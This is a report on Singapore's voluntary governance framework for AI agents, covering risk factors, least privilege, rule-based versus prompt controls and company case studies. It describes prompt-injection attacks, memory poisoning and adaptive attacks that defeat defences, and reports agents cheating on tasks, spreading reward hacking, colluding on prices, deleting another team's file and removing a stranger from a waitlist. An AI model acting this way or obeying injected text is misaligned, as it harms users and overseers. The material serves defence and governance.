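# Safeguards in Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI

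## What the framework is and which agent failures it addresses

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that use AI agents. An AI agent is software that takes a goal from a user, plans the steps towards it and carries them out, for instance by searching files, updating a customer database or making a payment. IMDA is a government agency under the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. It says it both develops and regulates the country's infocomm and media sectors, so it has an interest in companies adopting agents and in their doing so safely.

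Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of MDDI, announced the framework on 22 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world and an extension of the general AI governance framework that Singapore introduced in 2020. It is meant for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build them in-house or buy them from a vendor, and it treats companies that train the underlying models mainly as suppliers. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, though deployers remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Most of the advice is therefore phrased as what organisations "should consider".

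IMDA consulted technology companies and testing firms while drafting the framework, and some early reactions came from the same kinds of companies. Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world's first governance framework for agentic AI* included supportive comments from Google Cloud and from Resaro, which tests AI systems and so had a commercial stake in the subject. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reported in October that Resaro was among the first five companies accredited as third-party testers by the AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary.

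Version 1.0 of the framework dates from January. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that version 1.5 followed on 20 May 2026, during the ATxSummit technology conference. IMDA updated it again on 5 June. Version 1.5 draws on feedback from more than 60 companies and is about twice as long as version 1.0. Much of the added text consists of case studies from firms such as Tencent, Workday and the bank OCBC, but IMDA also added new risks, new factors for judging them and more advice on technical controls.

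Version 1.5 was still the current text in early December 2026, but more changes may come. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) reported on 7 October that a senior minister of state had told Parliament the government was reviewing how to adapt its frameworks to the greater autonomy of agents. A week later, IMDA launched a starter kit for testing agents, which builds on the framework without replacing it. On 4 November, another senior minister of state described further work on safeguards, including ways to verify an agent's identity, but according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), she announced no new version.

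### The parts of an agent

IMDA acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Software agents that follow fixed rules are much older than today's language models, but the framework concentrates on agents built on generative AI, usually a language model. Version 1.0 breaks such an agent into six parts.

Suppose a patient messages a clinic's appointment agent to ask whether a check-up can move to next week. A *model* processes the message and determines what the agent does next. The clinic's *instructions*, written in ordinary language, set out the agent's role and limits, such as booking only within opening hours and giving no medical advice. The agent's *memory* holds the conversation so far and perhaps the patient's earlier bookings. A simple chatbot may also have all three.

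The agent can also *plan*. The model writes out a sequence of steps, such as finding the existing booking, looking for free slots next week, offering two of them, changing the entry and sending a confirmation. To carry these out, it needs *tools*, which are functions that let it act on other systems. Here the tools are a calendar search, a calendar edit and a text-message service. The model only outputs a request that names a tool and supplies the inputs, such as a patient number and a date. The surrounding software runs the request and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step.

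*Protocols* are standard ways for an agent to communicate with tools and other agents. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers tools. If the calendar's supplier runs an MCP server, a program that offers the calendar's functions in the standard format, the clinic can connect its agent without writing code specific to that calendar. Google's Agent2Agent Protocol standardizes messages between agents.

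In version 1.5, IMDA adds two items to its description of an agent's usual parts: controls, and logging and monitoring. Controls include access restrictions, guardrails that check the agent's behaviour, and requirements for human approval. Version 1.0 already recommends such measures but treats them as things a deployer puts around an agent.

### Action-space and autonomy

Two agents with the same parts can differ greatly in what they can do, which IMDA attributes to differences in their action-space and autonomy. An agent's *action-space* is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Some tools work only inside a sandbox, a sealed environment where the agent cannot affect anything else, while others reach the organisation's own databases or outside services. Permission to read a record also allows much less than permission to change it. *Autonomy*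 is how far the agent decides for itself when and how to act towards its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely humans are involved. An agent that must follow a standard operating procedure (SOP), a fixed sequence of steps, has less autonomy than one told to use its own judgment.

Version 1.5 illustrates the distinction with a software engineering agent in four configurations.

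| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files but needs approval to read any particular one; cannot write to files or use the web | Browses the web, reads and changes files, but only with human approval at each step, a fixed SOP, or both |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a problem; cannot change files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys features and fixes on its own |

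The bottom-left agent can move freely through the files but cannot break the code. The top-right agent could break a great deal, and only the approver's attention or the quality of the procedure prevents it. A deployer can therefore trade one property against the other, but the two kinds of limit are not equally firm. An agent cannot use a tool it doesn't have, whatever the model outputs, whereas a procedure that exists only in the agent's instructions works only if the model follows it.

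Computer use agents fit this scheme poorly. Their main tool is a computer with a browser, which lets them click, scroll and type wherever a person could. This one tool allows a very large action-space, so counting an agent's tools gives little idea of what it can do.

For human involvement IMDA gives four levels:

- **Agent proposes, human operates.** A human reviews and approves every action. In version 1.0 the human also directs every step.
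- **Agent and human collaborate.** The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment. The human can pause it or take over at any time.
- **Agent operates, human approves.** The agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a preset amount.
- **Agent operates, human observes.** The agent completes its task without approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

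The two middle levels differ largely in their threshold for human approval. Any payment counts as significant, but only a large one counts as critical, and the deployer decides what is large. At the third level, the clinic's agent might move single appointments freely but ask before cancelling a whole day's list. At the fourth level, it would do both without asking, and the clinic might learn of a mistake only from the audit or when a patient arrives.

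### How agents fail

IMDA regards the underlying risks as familiar. Agents inherit the weaknesses of ordinary software and those of language models, including bias and hallucination, in which a model produces false statements as fluently as true ones. An agent's additional parts allow these weaknesses to cause new kinds of failure. A model that hallucinates while planning may produce a plan that cannot achieve the task. It may also call a tool that does not exist, or give the right tool the wrong input. Version 1.5 adds two subtler planning failures, in which the agent misreads what the user meant or drifts away from a plan that was sound at the start.

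Attackers can also cause failures. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent is likely to read, such as a web page, email or document, to make the agent follow them. This works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it cannot reliably tell which text to obey. If a message to the clinic contained a line asking for tomorrow's patient list, the agent might treat the request as part of its job. A chatbot without tools or private data could do little with such a request, but the clinic's agent can look up the list and send it. Protocols give attackers another route, since an untrusted MCP server may contain code that copies the user's data and sends it to an outsider.

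From these causes IMDA derives five harmful outcomes, the same five in both versions.

*Erroneous actions* are mistakes such as booking an appointment on the wrong date or producing flawed code. How serious they are depends on the setting. A wrong date may be a nuisance, or it may delay a patient's treatment.

*Unauthorised actions* fall outside the agent's permitted scope, as when an agent proceeds without the human approval that company policy requires. In an Australian case that Chee reported, an agent asked to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. The action was unauthorised because the user's request gave the agent no authority over other people's places.

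*Biased or unfair actions* occur when bias, a known fault of language models, affects an agent's decisions about people and firms. IMDA's examples are choosing vendors, paying out grants and hiring.

*Data breaches* expose or alter sensitive information. An attacker may exploit the agent, or the agent may fail to recognise that information is sensitive and disclose it. In another of Chee's cases, which involved no attacker, Meta's Muse agent shared the home address of a Facebook Marketplace seller in Canada and arranged for a buyer to turn up there without the seller's knowledge.

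*Disruption to connected systems* covers damage to the systems an agent is connected to. An agent might delete the code that runs a live service or overwhelm an outside system with requests.

The five categories overlap, so they serve better as a checklist than as a classification. For example, an agent that deletes a codebase without permission has both taken an unauthorised action and disrupted a connected system. All five describe an agent that malfunctions or that an attacker has turned against its deployer, so they do not cover a fraudster whose agent works as intended. The government does not regard the subject as settled either. *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood* (Young, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Teo called the errors and risks of agentic AI "honestly not completely well understood".

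### Risks from several agents working together

Organisations often split a job among several agents. The agents may work in sequence, each taking the previous one's output, or under a supervising agent that calls on specialists. In a swarm, they work at the same time and hand tasks to one another. Splitting the job can improve safety because the deployer can give each agent only the tools for its part. But the agents also share context, memory and unfinished results, so sensitive data can end up with a less secure agent or be logged unintentionally.

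Version 1.0 names two risks at this level. Errors can cascade, as when one agent invents an inventory figure and the agents after it order far too much or too little stock. Agents can also interact unpredictably, as when those managing machines and those managing inventory create a bottleneck. Version 1.5 extends the first risk to single agents, whose mistakes can grow from step to step, and adds that agents may act too quickly for human overseers to stop them in time. It then gives a longer list of multi-agent risks, but notes that researchers are still studying how far these differ in kind from single-agent risks.

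*Agent sprawl* is the most mundane of these failures. An organisation keeps creating agents without central management, until it loses track of where they came from and older and newer ones do not communicate well. This can happen even if every agent does its own job properly.

Three further risks concern collaboration. In *miscoordination*, agents on the same task interpret the user's intent differently and work towards different goals. In *conflict*, their goals differ by design: a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Each agent works as intended, so testing either one alone would not reveal the problem. In *collusion*, agents behave as if they had coordinated, although nobody told them to. For example, pricing agents at rival companies might watch one another's prices and settle on higher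 ones instead of competing. Researchers have already studied this behaviour in pricing algorithms, but IMDA describes the research on agents built on language models as still under way.

The last item is *emergent behaviour*, which arises when agents are combined and cannot be predicted by testing each agent separately. It is hard to predict partly because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. If each agent can respond to a situation in ten ways, three agents have 1,000 possible combinations of responses and six have a million. Prediction is even harder when the agents belong to different organisations, because a deployer usually cannot inspect the inner workings of another company's system, let alone test the two together in every combination.

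### The four dimensions

IMDA groups its recommendations into four dimensions. Deployers should *assess and bound the risks upfront* by choosing suitable uses and limiting what an agent can reach. They should *make humans meaningfully accountable* by allocating responsibility and deciding where a person must approve an action. They should *implement technical controls and processes*, including tests before launch and monitoring after it. They should *enable end-user responsibility* by informing and training the people who work with agents. The order follows the life of a project, but version 1.5 describes the dimensions as an iterative process. If monitoring reveals an anomaly, the deployer should return to the risk assessment and, if necessary, tighten the agent's limits.

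## Deciding whether a task is suitable for an agent

Before deployers limit or test an agent, they have to decide whether to use one for the task. IMDA recommends identifying the risks of a proposed use and weighing them against its benefits. It notes that some tasks are better suited to a deterministic workflow, meaning ordinary software that follows fixed rules every time. For example, a clinic doesn't need an agent to text patients a reminder the day before an appointment, because a scheduled program can do this cheaply and cannot misread what anyone meant. An agent becomes worth considering when patients write in their own words and the right response depends on the message.

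### The risk factors

IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood (the probability that something goes wrong) and impact (the severity of the harm if it does). It lists five factors for each and illustrates them by contrasting two agents.

| Factor | Affects | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of error | Impact | Summarises internal meetings | Carries out financial transactions |
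| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Sees only public information | Needs customers' personal data |
| Access to external systems | Impact | Uses only sandboxed or internal tools | Sends data to outside services |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reads a database, or has a few set tools | Writes to the database, or can operate any user interface |
| Reversibility of actions | Impact | Schedules meetings | Emails people outside the organisation |
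| Autonomy | Likelihood | Follows an SOP | Uses its own judgment at every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Extracts action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy to outside requests |
| Exposure to external systems | Likelihood | Searches a knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | Browses the web, with its untrusted data |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | Built and maintained in-house | Bought from a vendor that discloses little |
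| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent working through a fixed sequence | Several agents that decide together and hand over tasks |

The last two factors are new in version 1.5. The others match those in Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI*, a law-firm summary of version 1.0.

Access to external systems increases both the impact and the likelihood of harm. The impact is greater because an agent can leak data to an outside service or overload it with requests, and the likelihood is greater because outside content may contain prompt injections. A deployer can sometimes reduce one without the other. For example, an agent that can read the web but cannot send anything out is still exposed to prompt injections, but it has few ways to leak data.

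Reversibility is easy to misjudge, because undoing a change in a database does not always undo its effects. The clinic's staff can restore a deleted appointment in seconds, unless another patient has taken the slot. IMDA gives contracts and sales as examples of changes that become hard to reverse because they create further obligations.

Access to sensitive data becomes riskier if the agent has persistent memory, which carries information from one session to the next. An agent that stores one patient's complaint could repeat it to another patient. A clinic would also probably buy its agent from a vendor, and might then know little about how the agent works or where patients' data goes. IMDA advises deployers who rely on a vendor to consider how far this limits their visibility and control.

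### Why long tasks fail more often

Task complexity depends partly on the number of steps, since more steps mean more chances to fail. If each of a task's *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 82% of the time and a 100-step task about 37%. To complete 95% of its 20-step tasks, an agent would have to get each step right about 99.74% of the time.

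This calculation, which is not IMDA's, assumes that every step must succeed, that steps fail independently, and that the agent never recovers from a failure. If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors, it in effect succeeds at 99.5% of steps, which raises its completion rate on 20-step tasks to about 90%.

Steps also probably don't fail independently, since errors often share a cause. An agent that misreads a policy at the start may get every later step wrong. Errors are then concentrated in a few runs, and more of the other runs are flawless. In the extreme case, where all 20 steps succeed or fail together, the task succeeds 99% of the time, but each failed run contains 20 mistakes. IMDA's warning about compounding errors concerns the size of a failure, not its frequency. A deployer therefore needs to know how often whole tasks fail and how badly, which a success rate for single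 steps doesn't show.

Failures can also spread from one agent to another, which supports IMDA's decision to add system complexity to the factors. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, on reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task to pass an automated check. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Agents also went on to cheat on new problems. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

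A deployer that assessed each of these agents separately would have badly underestimated the group's risk. The result applies most directly to agents that can see one another's work, because a cheat has fewer ways to spread when agents only pass finished output down a fixed sequence.

### Following untrusted data through the system

The risk factors indicate how exposed an agent is, but not how an attacker would exploit it. IMDA therefore suggests threat modelling, in which the deployer writes out the specific sequences of actions an attacker might take to compromise the system. Common threats include tool misuse, the takeover of an agent's privileges, and memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful content in the agent's memory. The deployer can then choose controls aimed at each scenario. IMDA advises updating the scenarios regularly.

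Agentic systems can become too complex for anyone to list such scenarios from memory, so IMDA also recommends a method called *taint tracing*. The deployer maps all the workflows and interactions in the system and tracks how untrusted data can move through them. In the clinic, a patient's message is untrusted, and once the model has read it, the sender may have influenced any later output, including the model's requests to the calendar and the text-message service. If the agent saves a note about the conversation, the taint passes into its memory and may affect how it deals with someone else weeks later. The clinic can use the map to see where it could add a control, such as a check on what the agent saves.

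Taint tracing works best on a fixed workflow. An agent that chooses its own steps may take an unmapped path, so the deployer has to map every path the agent's permissions allow. This is hardly feasible for a computer use agent.

IMDA refers deployers to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) for instructions on both methods. CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* presents them in an addendum that system owners should read alongside its earlier guidelines on securing AI systems. IMDA still cited the addendum as a draft in its text of 5 June 2026. The title of CSA's own page omits the word "draft", but that alone does not establish that the text is final. In its feedback, the American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, or AmChamSG (2026), welcomed CSA's explicit confirmation that the addendum is not intended to be mandatory and singled out taint tracing as a useful addition.

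### From capabilities to risks to controls

GovTech Singapore, the agency that builds the government's digital services, starts from what the agent can do, whereas threat modelling starts from the attacker. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) introduced GovTech Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, which IMDA drew on to describe an agent's parts. Under the framework, risk comes from the system's components, its design and its capabilities. GovTech Singapore's *Introducing the ARC Framework* defines a capability as an action together with the tool or resource that makes it possible. Running code, for example, combines the act of executing with a program that can execute the code.

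ARC links each source of risk to specific risks, and each risk to technical controls. Suppose the clinic's agent can send text messages. It might send a patient's details to the wrong person, so a matching control would let it text only the number on that patient's record. If the clinic removes the agent's ability to text, it removes this risk and no longer needs the control. ARC treats baseline risks separately from those that come with a particular capability.

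GovTech Singapore's *Why ARC* presents this structure as a way to stay flexible. An organisation does not have to list every possible agent risk upfront, because each new capability adds its own risks to the assessment. This makes ARC more specific than IMDA's factors. A deployer can learn from the factors that write access is riskier than read access, and can use ARC to identify the particular harm and a remedy for it.

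Applying ARC still takes judgment and work. GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* asks organisations to adapt the list of capabilities to their field and to set their own criteria for which risks are relevant, based on how much risk they are willing to take. *ARCvisor (2025)* describes manual risk assessments as slow, error-prone and hard to keep up to date, and presents a web tool that automates them. The tool uses the user's detailed description of the system to produce an assessment with recommended controls, so it may miss the risks of a capability that the user forgets to mention.

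### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

Version 1.5 includes a case study of such an assessment from Dayos, a Singapore-based company that sells AI automation for business software. Dayos replaced its own ServiceNow system, a commercial product for managing IT requests, with an agent built on its Hero platform. The changeover took 45 days and cut licensing costs by $121,000 a year. The agent reads every internal IT ticket, determines how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person.

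Before the launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake by the agent would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a human could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to place each type in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.** Low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | It proposes a solution and adjusts it until the user is satisfied, without an engineer. A reviewer audits a selection of its actions biweekly. |
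| **2.** Moderate severity, partially reversible | 30% | Changes to the list of accounts, failed connections between systems | It checks logs, queries connected systems, and writes up the probable cause and a proposed fix. An engineer must approve the fix before anything runs. |
| **3.** High severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Changes to live software, security settings and permissions | Nothing. Dayos may reconsider specific actions as safeguards improve. |

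This exercise is useful largely because Dayos assessed each type of ticket separately. If it had assessed IT support as a single use, it would have had to either keep the agent from handling password resets or let the agent change live software.

Two of the three questions concern impact, and the third concerns whether a person could catch a mistake in time. None covers how likely the agent is to make one. This is understandable before launch, when a company has little evidence of how often its agent fails. After launch, the audits could provide that evidence, since the agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for every tier 1 action. The case study reports the savings but no error rates, so it shows how Dayos made its decisions but not whether they were right.

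Some of the decisions are open to question. Errors in tier 1 can cause lasting damage, although Dayos regards every action in that tier as reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can reverse the reset, but nobody can take back what the impostor has read in the meantime. The user's confirmation offers no protection, because the user is the impostor. Access requests carry a similar risk, and the case study does not explain how they differ from the permission changes in tier 3. The agent also classifies the tickets itself. If it mistakes a tier 2 ticket for tier 1, it might act without the engineer's approval, unless its permissions prevent this.

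### What the method leaves to the deployer

Dayos had to devise its own scoring because IMDA gives no formula for combining the factors and no threshold above which a task is unsuitable. The choice of formula can decide the outcome. Suppose a deployer rates an agent from 1 to 3 on each of the five impact factors, giving it a 3 on reversibility and a 1 on the other four. Under IMDA's advice, the deployer could average the scores and get 1.4, which looks safe, or go by the worst factor and get 3, which might lead it to reject the agent.

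The deployer also decides whether to accept the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after it has applied its safeguards. This gives it much discretion over harm to other people. For example, a clinic saves money by using an agent, but its patients suffer much of the harm from a missed appointment or a leaked record, so the clinic may accept more risk than they would.

IMDA's factors also omit the choice of model. Two deployers building the same agent for the same task could reach the same assessment even if one had chosen a far less reliable model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, shows how much the choice of model can matter. Gray Swan, an AI testing company, ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated to complete an ordinary task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon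 in 8.0%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent meant to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

These rates do not predict how often an agent would cheat in a particular company's work. The margins of error are also wide, with Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%, for example, having a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers. Cheating can also go undetected. Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating in their own evaluations, and they treat their results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Still, these uncertainties are too small to explain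 a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

Models rank differently depending on the hazard, so a deployer cannot choose one by its cheating rate alone. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against prompt injection. A clinic whose agent handles messages from strangers might give that result more weight than the cheating rate. IMDA calls its list of factors non-exhaustive, so deployers can add the choice of model to it. Testing before launch may also expose a bad choice, but only after the deployer has judged the task suitable.

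There is a reasonable case for keeping the criteria flexible. The framework is for hospitals and banks as well as software companies, and a threshold strict enough for payments would rule out many harmless uses. Any fixed threshold would also soon be out of date. Dayos expects to revisit its third tier, and a new model can change the likelihood of failure even if the task stays the same. A formula might make rough judgments look precise. AmChamSG called a risk-based approach "appropriate and necessary" for technologies that are still evolving, although it represents businesses that would have to comply with anything stricter.

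Before it assesses a particular agent, a deployer can write down how it will combine the factors and what level of risk it will refuse, even if the criteria are flexible. Otherwise, a team that already wants to use the agent can adjust the criteria until the agent passes.

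## Limiting an agent's tools, freedom and reach

A deployer that has found a suitable task can reduce the remaining risk by restricting the agent. IMDA advises deployers to consider limiting the tools and data the agent can reach, its freedom to choose its own steps, and the damage it can do if it malfunctions. All three limits date from version 1.0. Version 1.5 adds advice on enforcing them, and researchers have measured how well some of these methods withstand attacks.

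### The three limits

Under the principle of *least privilege*, an agent gets only the tools and data that its task requires. The clinic's appointment agent does not need medical notes, so the clinic should block the agent's access to them, even if the same database holds both notes and appointments. The agent then cannot leak the notes, even if it makes a mistake or an attacker takes control of it.

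IMDA gives the example of a coding assistant that may not need a broad web search tool, especially if it already has the latest software documentation. Removing the tool keeps the assistant from reading untrusted web pages. Version 1.5 also suggests dividing agents by function, such as using separate agents for the IT helpdesk and HR self-service. Someone who manipulates the helpdesk agent then can't use it to reach salary records.

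How much each tool can do also matters, as it does with computer use agents. If the clinic gives its agent a tool that runs any database command, the agent can delete the whole calendar. It can't do this with a tool that only moves one existing appointment to a free slot. Least privilege may therefore require a deployer to build narrower tools as well as giving the agent fewer of them.

Deployers usually limit an agent's freedom with a standard operating procedure (SOP). IMDA recommends SOPs for process-driven tasks, where they make an agent more consistent and predictable. The deployer can write the procedure into the agent's instructions or build it into the surrounding software, which then calls the model for one step at a time. Version 1.5 of the framework describes the software approach as more robust, since the model cannot skip a step that the software controls.

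Bank of Singapore, the private banking arm of OCBC, uses agents in a workflow of this kind. The workflow produces a memo on each client's source of wealth from documents such as tax submissions, annual reports and dividend statements. The agents extract information, draft the memo and check it, but they start only when a predefined workflow triggers them. They have no authority to make decisions, including those about credit, risk or whether to accept a client. People review the agents' work after the document assessment and again at the end.

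This arrangement prevents an agent from approving a client by mistake, but the agents still influence the decision. If a draft leaves out a doubtful source of income, the reviewer may never learn of it. The review after the document assessment can catch such an omission before the agents write a persuasive memo based on the incomplete assessment.

The third limit is containment. IMDA suggests running agents in self-contained environments with limited access to data and networks, particularly for high-risk tasks such as executing code. A coding agent that works on a copy of the files and has no network connection can damage the copy but not the live service. IMDA also recommends mechanisms and procedures for taking a malfunctioning agent offline. Taking an agent offline stops further damage but does not reverse what it has already done. If the clinic disconnects its agent, which takes seconds,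 it still cannot recall the texts already sent, and someone has to take over the bookings.

MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, by default confines agents that come with software it buys to the vendor's own platform. Vendors test their agents in their own products, but perhaps nobody has thoroughly tested what happens when an agent acts across several companies' systems.

MSD also sorts agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as their permissions, data and amount of human oversight. Agents at lower levels get a lightweight review, and those in the middle need an AI impact assessment. Agents at higher levels go to the company's architecture reviewers and are tested where appropriate. MSD considers monitoring insufficient for the highest levels, and will not enable them until it has in place a gateway, now being built, that enforces its policies while agents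 run.

### Rules in the software or in the prompt

Any of these limits can be a *prompt-layer control*, which the deployer writes into the agent's instructions, or a *rule-based control*, which the surrounding system enforces through fixed logic. In version 1.5, IMDA prefers rule-based controls, especially for higher-risk actions. Version 1.0 recommends controls of both kinds but does not state this preference.

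Suppose a shop allows an agent to refund up to $200 per order. With a prompt-layer control, the shop writes this limit into the agent's instructions, and the payment tool pays whatever the model requests. The model might miscalculate, lose track of the instruction in a long conversation, or follow a customer's instruction to ignore the limit. If the model obeyed the limit in 99.9% of 10,000 conversations, it would exceed it in ten, and nothing would cap those ten refunds.

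With a rule-based control, the payment tool itself enforces the limit. If the model requests $900, the tool compares that amount with the $200 limit, rejects the request and returns an error. The result is the same whether the model made a mistake or an attacker manipulated it, because the tool checks only the amount, not the customer's message.

The shop still has to choose the right rule. A rule that checks each payment separately would allow five refunds of $180 on the same order, totaling $900, so the tool should add up all refunds on an order. It should also take the purchase price from the shop's records, not from the agent's request, and pay only to the original card. If the agent can issue vouchers too, they need their own limit. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it may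 take there, so the shop needs these rules even when the agent's login is valid.

A well-designed rule limits the loss but does not make the agent's decisions correct. The agent could still refund $150 to someone who is not entitled to it. The rule can also contain a programming error, which would affect every refund.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company based in Hong Kong, uses a similar limit for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the authorised limits and blocks any that exceed them.

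IMDA also prefers system-level safeguards because they are more consistent. Users tend to write prompt-layer safeguards differently, whereas an organisation can define a system-level rule once and apply it to everyone. Where a deployer has to rely on less predictable limits, IMDA advises adding monitoring or human review.

### Checks that need a model, and checks during a run

Some limits are hard to write as fixed rules. An email tool can easily block addresses outside the company, but a list of banned words would miss some threats made in ordinary language and could block legitimate complaints that quote an insult. IMDA accepts that model-based safeguards, in which a second model checks the text and allows or blocks it, can work best for such harmful content. The second model will sometimes be wrong, and an attacker may be able to fool it, so it makes more sense as an addition to the address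 rule than as a replacement.

Cyber Sierra, a Singapore-based compliance company, combines model judgment with fixed rules. Its TracyAI system answers security questionnaires from a client's policies, evidence and earlier answers. At a large financial institution in Hong Kong, it cut a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. A language model judges whether each draft answers the question, matches the evidence and avoids invented claims. A separate check scores the draft on measures such as faithfulness to the source documents. The agent then revises its answer. If the answer does not pass both checks within three attempts, the system ends the run.

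The three-attempt limit stops the agent from revising forever, but it doesn't help if the judge accepts a false answer. One frequent cause of false answers was that the agent relied on expired documents. Cyber Sierra's team therefore recorded each document's version and expiry date and used this information to select only current documents before the agent began to write.

Version 1.5 also introduces *runtime controls*, which monitor an agent and intervene while it works. One example is a rate limit, which caps how often an agent can use a tool. If the shop allows 20 refunds an hour at up to $200 each, the agent can pay out at most $4,000 an hour, or $12,000 if staff take three hours to notice a fault and disconnect it. The $200 limit alone would not guarantee this, because a faulty agent could process thousands of orders in that time. Input validation, another of IMDA's examples, catches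 harmful responses before the system acts on them.

### Sample controls for each part of an agent

IMDA gives example controls for different parts of an agent. It does not label each one as prompt-layer or rule-based, but most are clearly one or the other.

| Part | Sample controls | How they work |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Prompt the agent to compare its plan with the user's instructions; prompt it to summarise the task and ask for clarification; log its plan and reasoning | Mostly prompt-layer; the log lets the user check the plan |
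| Tools | Require strict input formats; apply least privilege; withhold write access to sensitive databases unless strictly necessary; let the user take over to enter passwords | Mostly rule-based |
| Protocols | Use standard protocols where they apply; connect only to MCP servers on a trusted list; run code in a sandbox | Mostly rule-based |
| Messages between agents (version 1.5 only) | Require structured messages instead of free text; limit shared memory | Mostly rule-based |

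The planning controls are the weakest against an attacker because they rely on the model to check its own work, and a model that has accepted a false instruction may also confirm that its plan is sound. They are more useful against misunderstandings. If a patient asks for "Friday", the clinic's agent can ask which Friday and avoid a mistake that no fixed rule would detect.

Strict input formats catch a different kind of error. The clinic's calendar tool can reject a nonexistent date or a patient number that matches no record, either of which a model might make up, but it cannot detect a valid date that is wrong.

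Limiting an agent to a list of trusted MCP servers prevents it from connecting to unknown ones. Version 1.5 suggests that deployers could also use MCP to filter sensitive data and log every interaction. But a trusted server can still deliver untrusted content, such as an email that contains a prompt injection.

Structured messages address a similar problem between agents. Suppose an inventory agent tells a purchasing agent to reorder stock. If it writes in free text, it might also pass on an instruction that an attacker planted in a supplier's document. A message limited to a product code, a whole number and a delivery date has no room for such an instruction, but this protection is lost if the developers add an open field for notes. The format also doesn't prevent a plausible but false number, so the purchasing system might need a limit on order size.

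### How well the defences hold up against prompt injection

Researchers test defences by giving agents simulated tasks and planting hostile instructions in the material the agents read. They measure how often the attacks succeed and how many legitimate tasks are completed. One common benchmark, AgentDojo, has 97 user tasks and 629 injection tasks, according to *AgentSys* (2026).

Prompt-layer defences are much less effective against attackers who adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested two such defences on AgentDojo. One marks off trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after untrusted text. Attack success rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with attacks adapted to the defence. The study covered 12 defences in all, and adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had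 originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found prompts more effective, but against fixed attacks. They tested 19 models on 40 computing tasks with 56 kinds of attack, and on average 19.6% of attacks succeeded without a defence. They then compared defences on five models, using 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. Without a defence, 58.2% of these attacks succeeded. The most effective prompt told the model to obey only the user's marked request, with a reminder repeated after every step, and reduced the rate to 14.3%.

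Other methods did less well. Labelling the source of each piece of text reduced the rate by 32.5 percentage points, and paraphrasing reduced it by 16.3. Two safety classifiers, model-based checks designed for chatbots, left it at about 44%. This result matters for deployers who plan to buy such a filter and use it unchanged with an agent.

The 14.3% figure is probably too optimistic, because a determined attacker could adapt to the new prompt and the language model used to judge the results tended to miss successful attacks. The effect on ordinary work also varied between models. With the strongest prompt, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 42.4 percentage points more of its tasks under attack, while Gemma 3 12B completed 16.9 points fewer. All five models were small or old by late 2026, so newer ones may behave differently.

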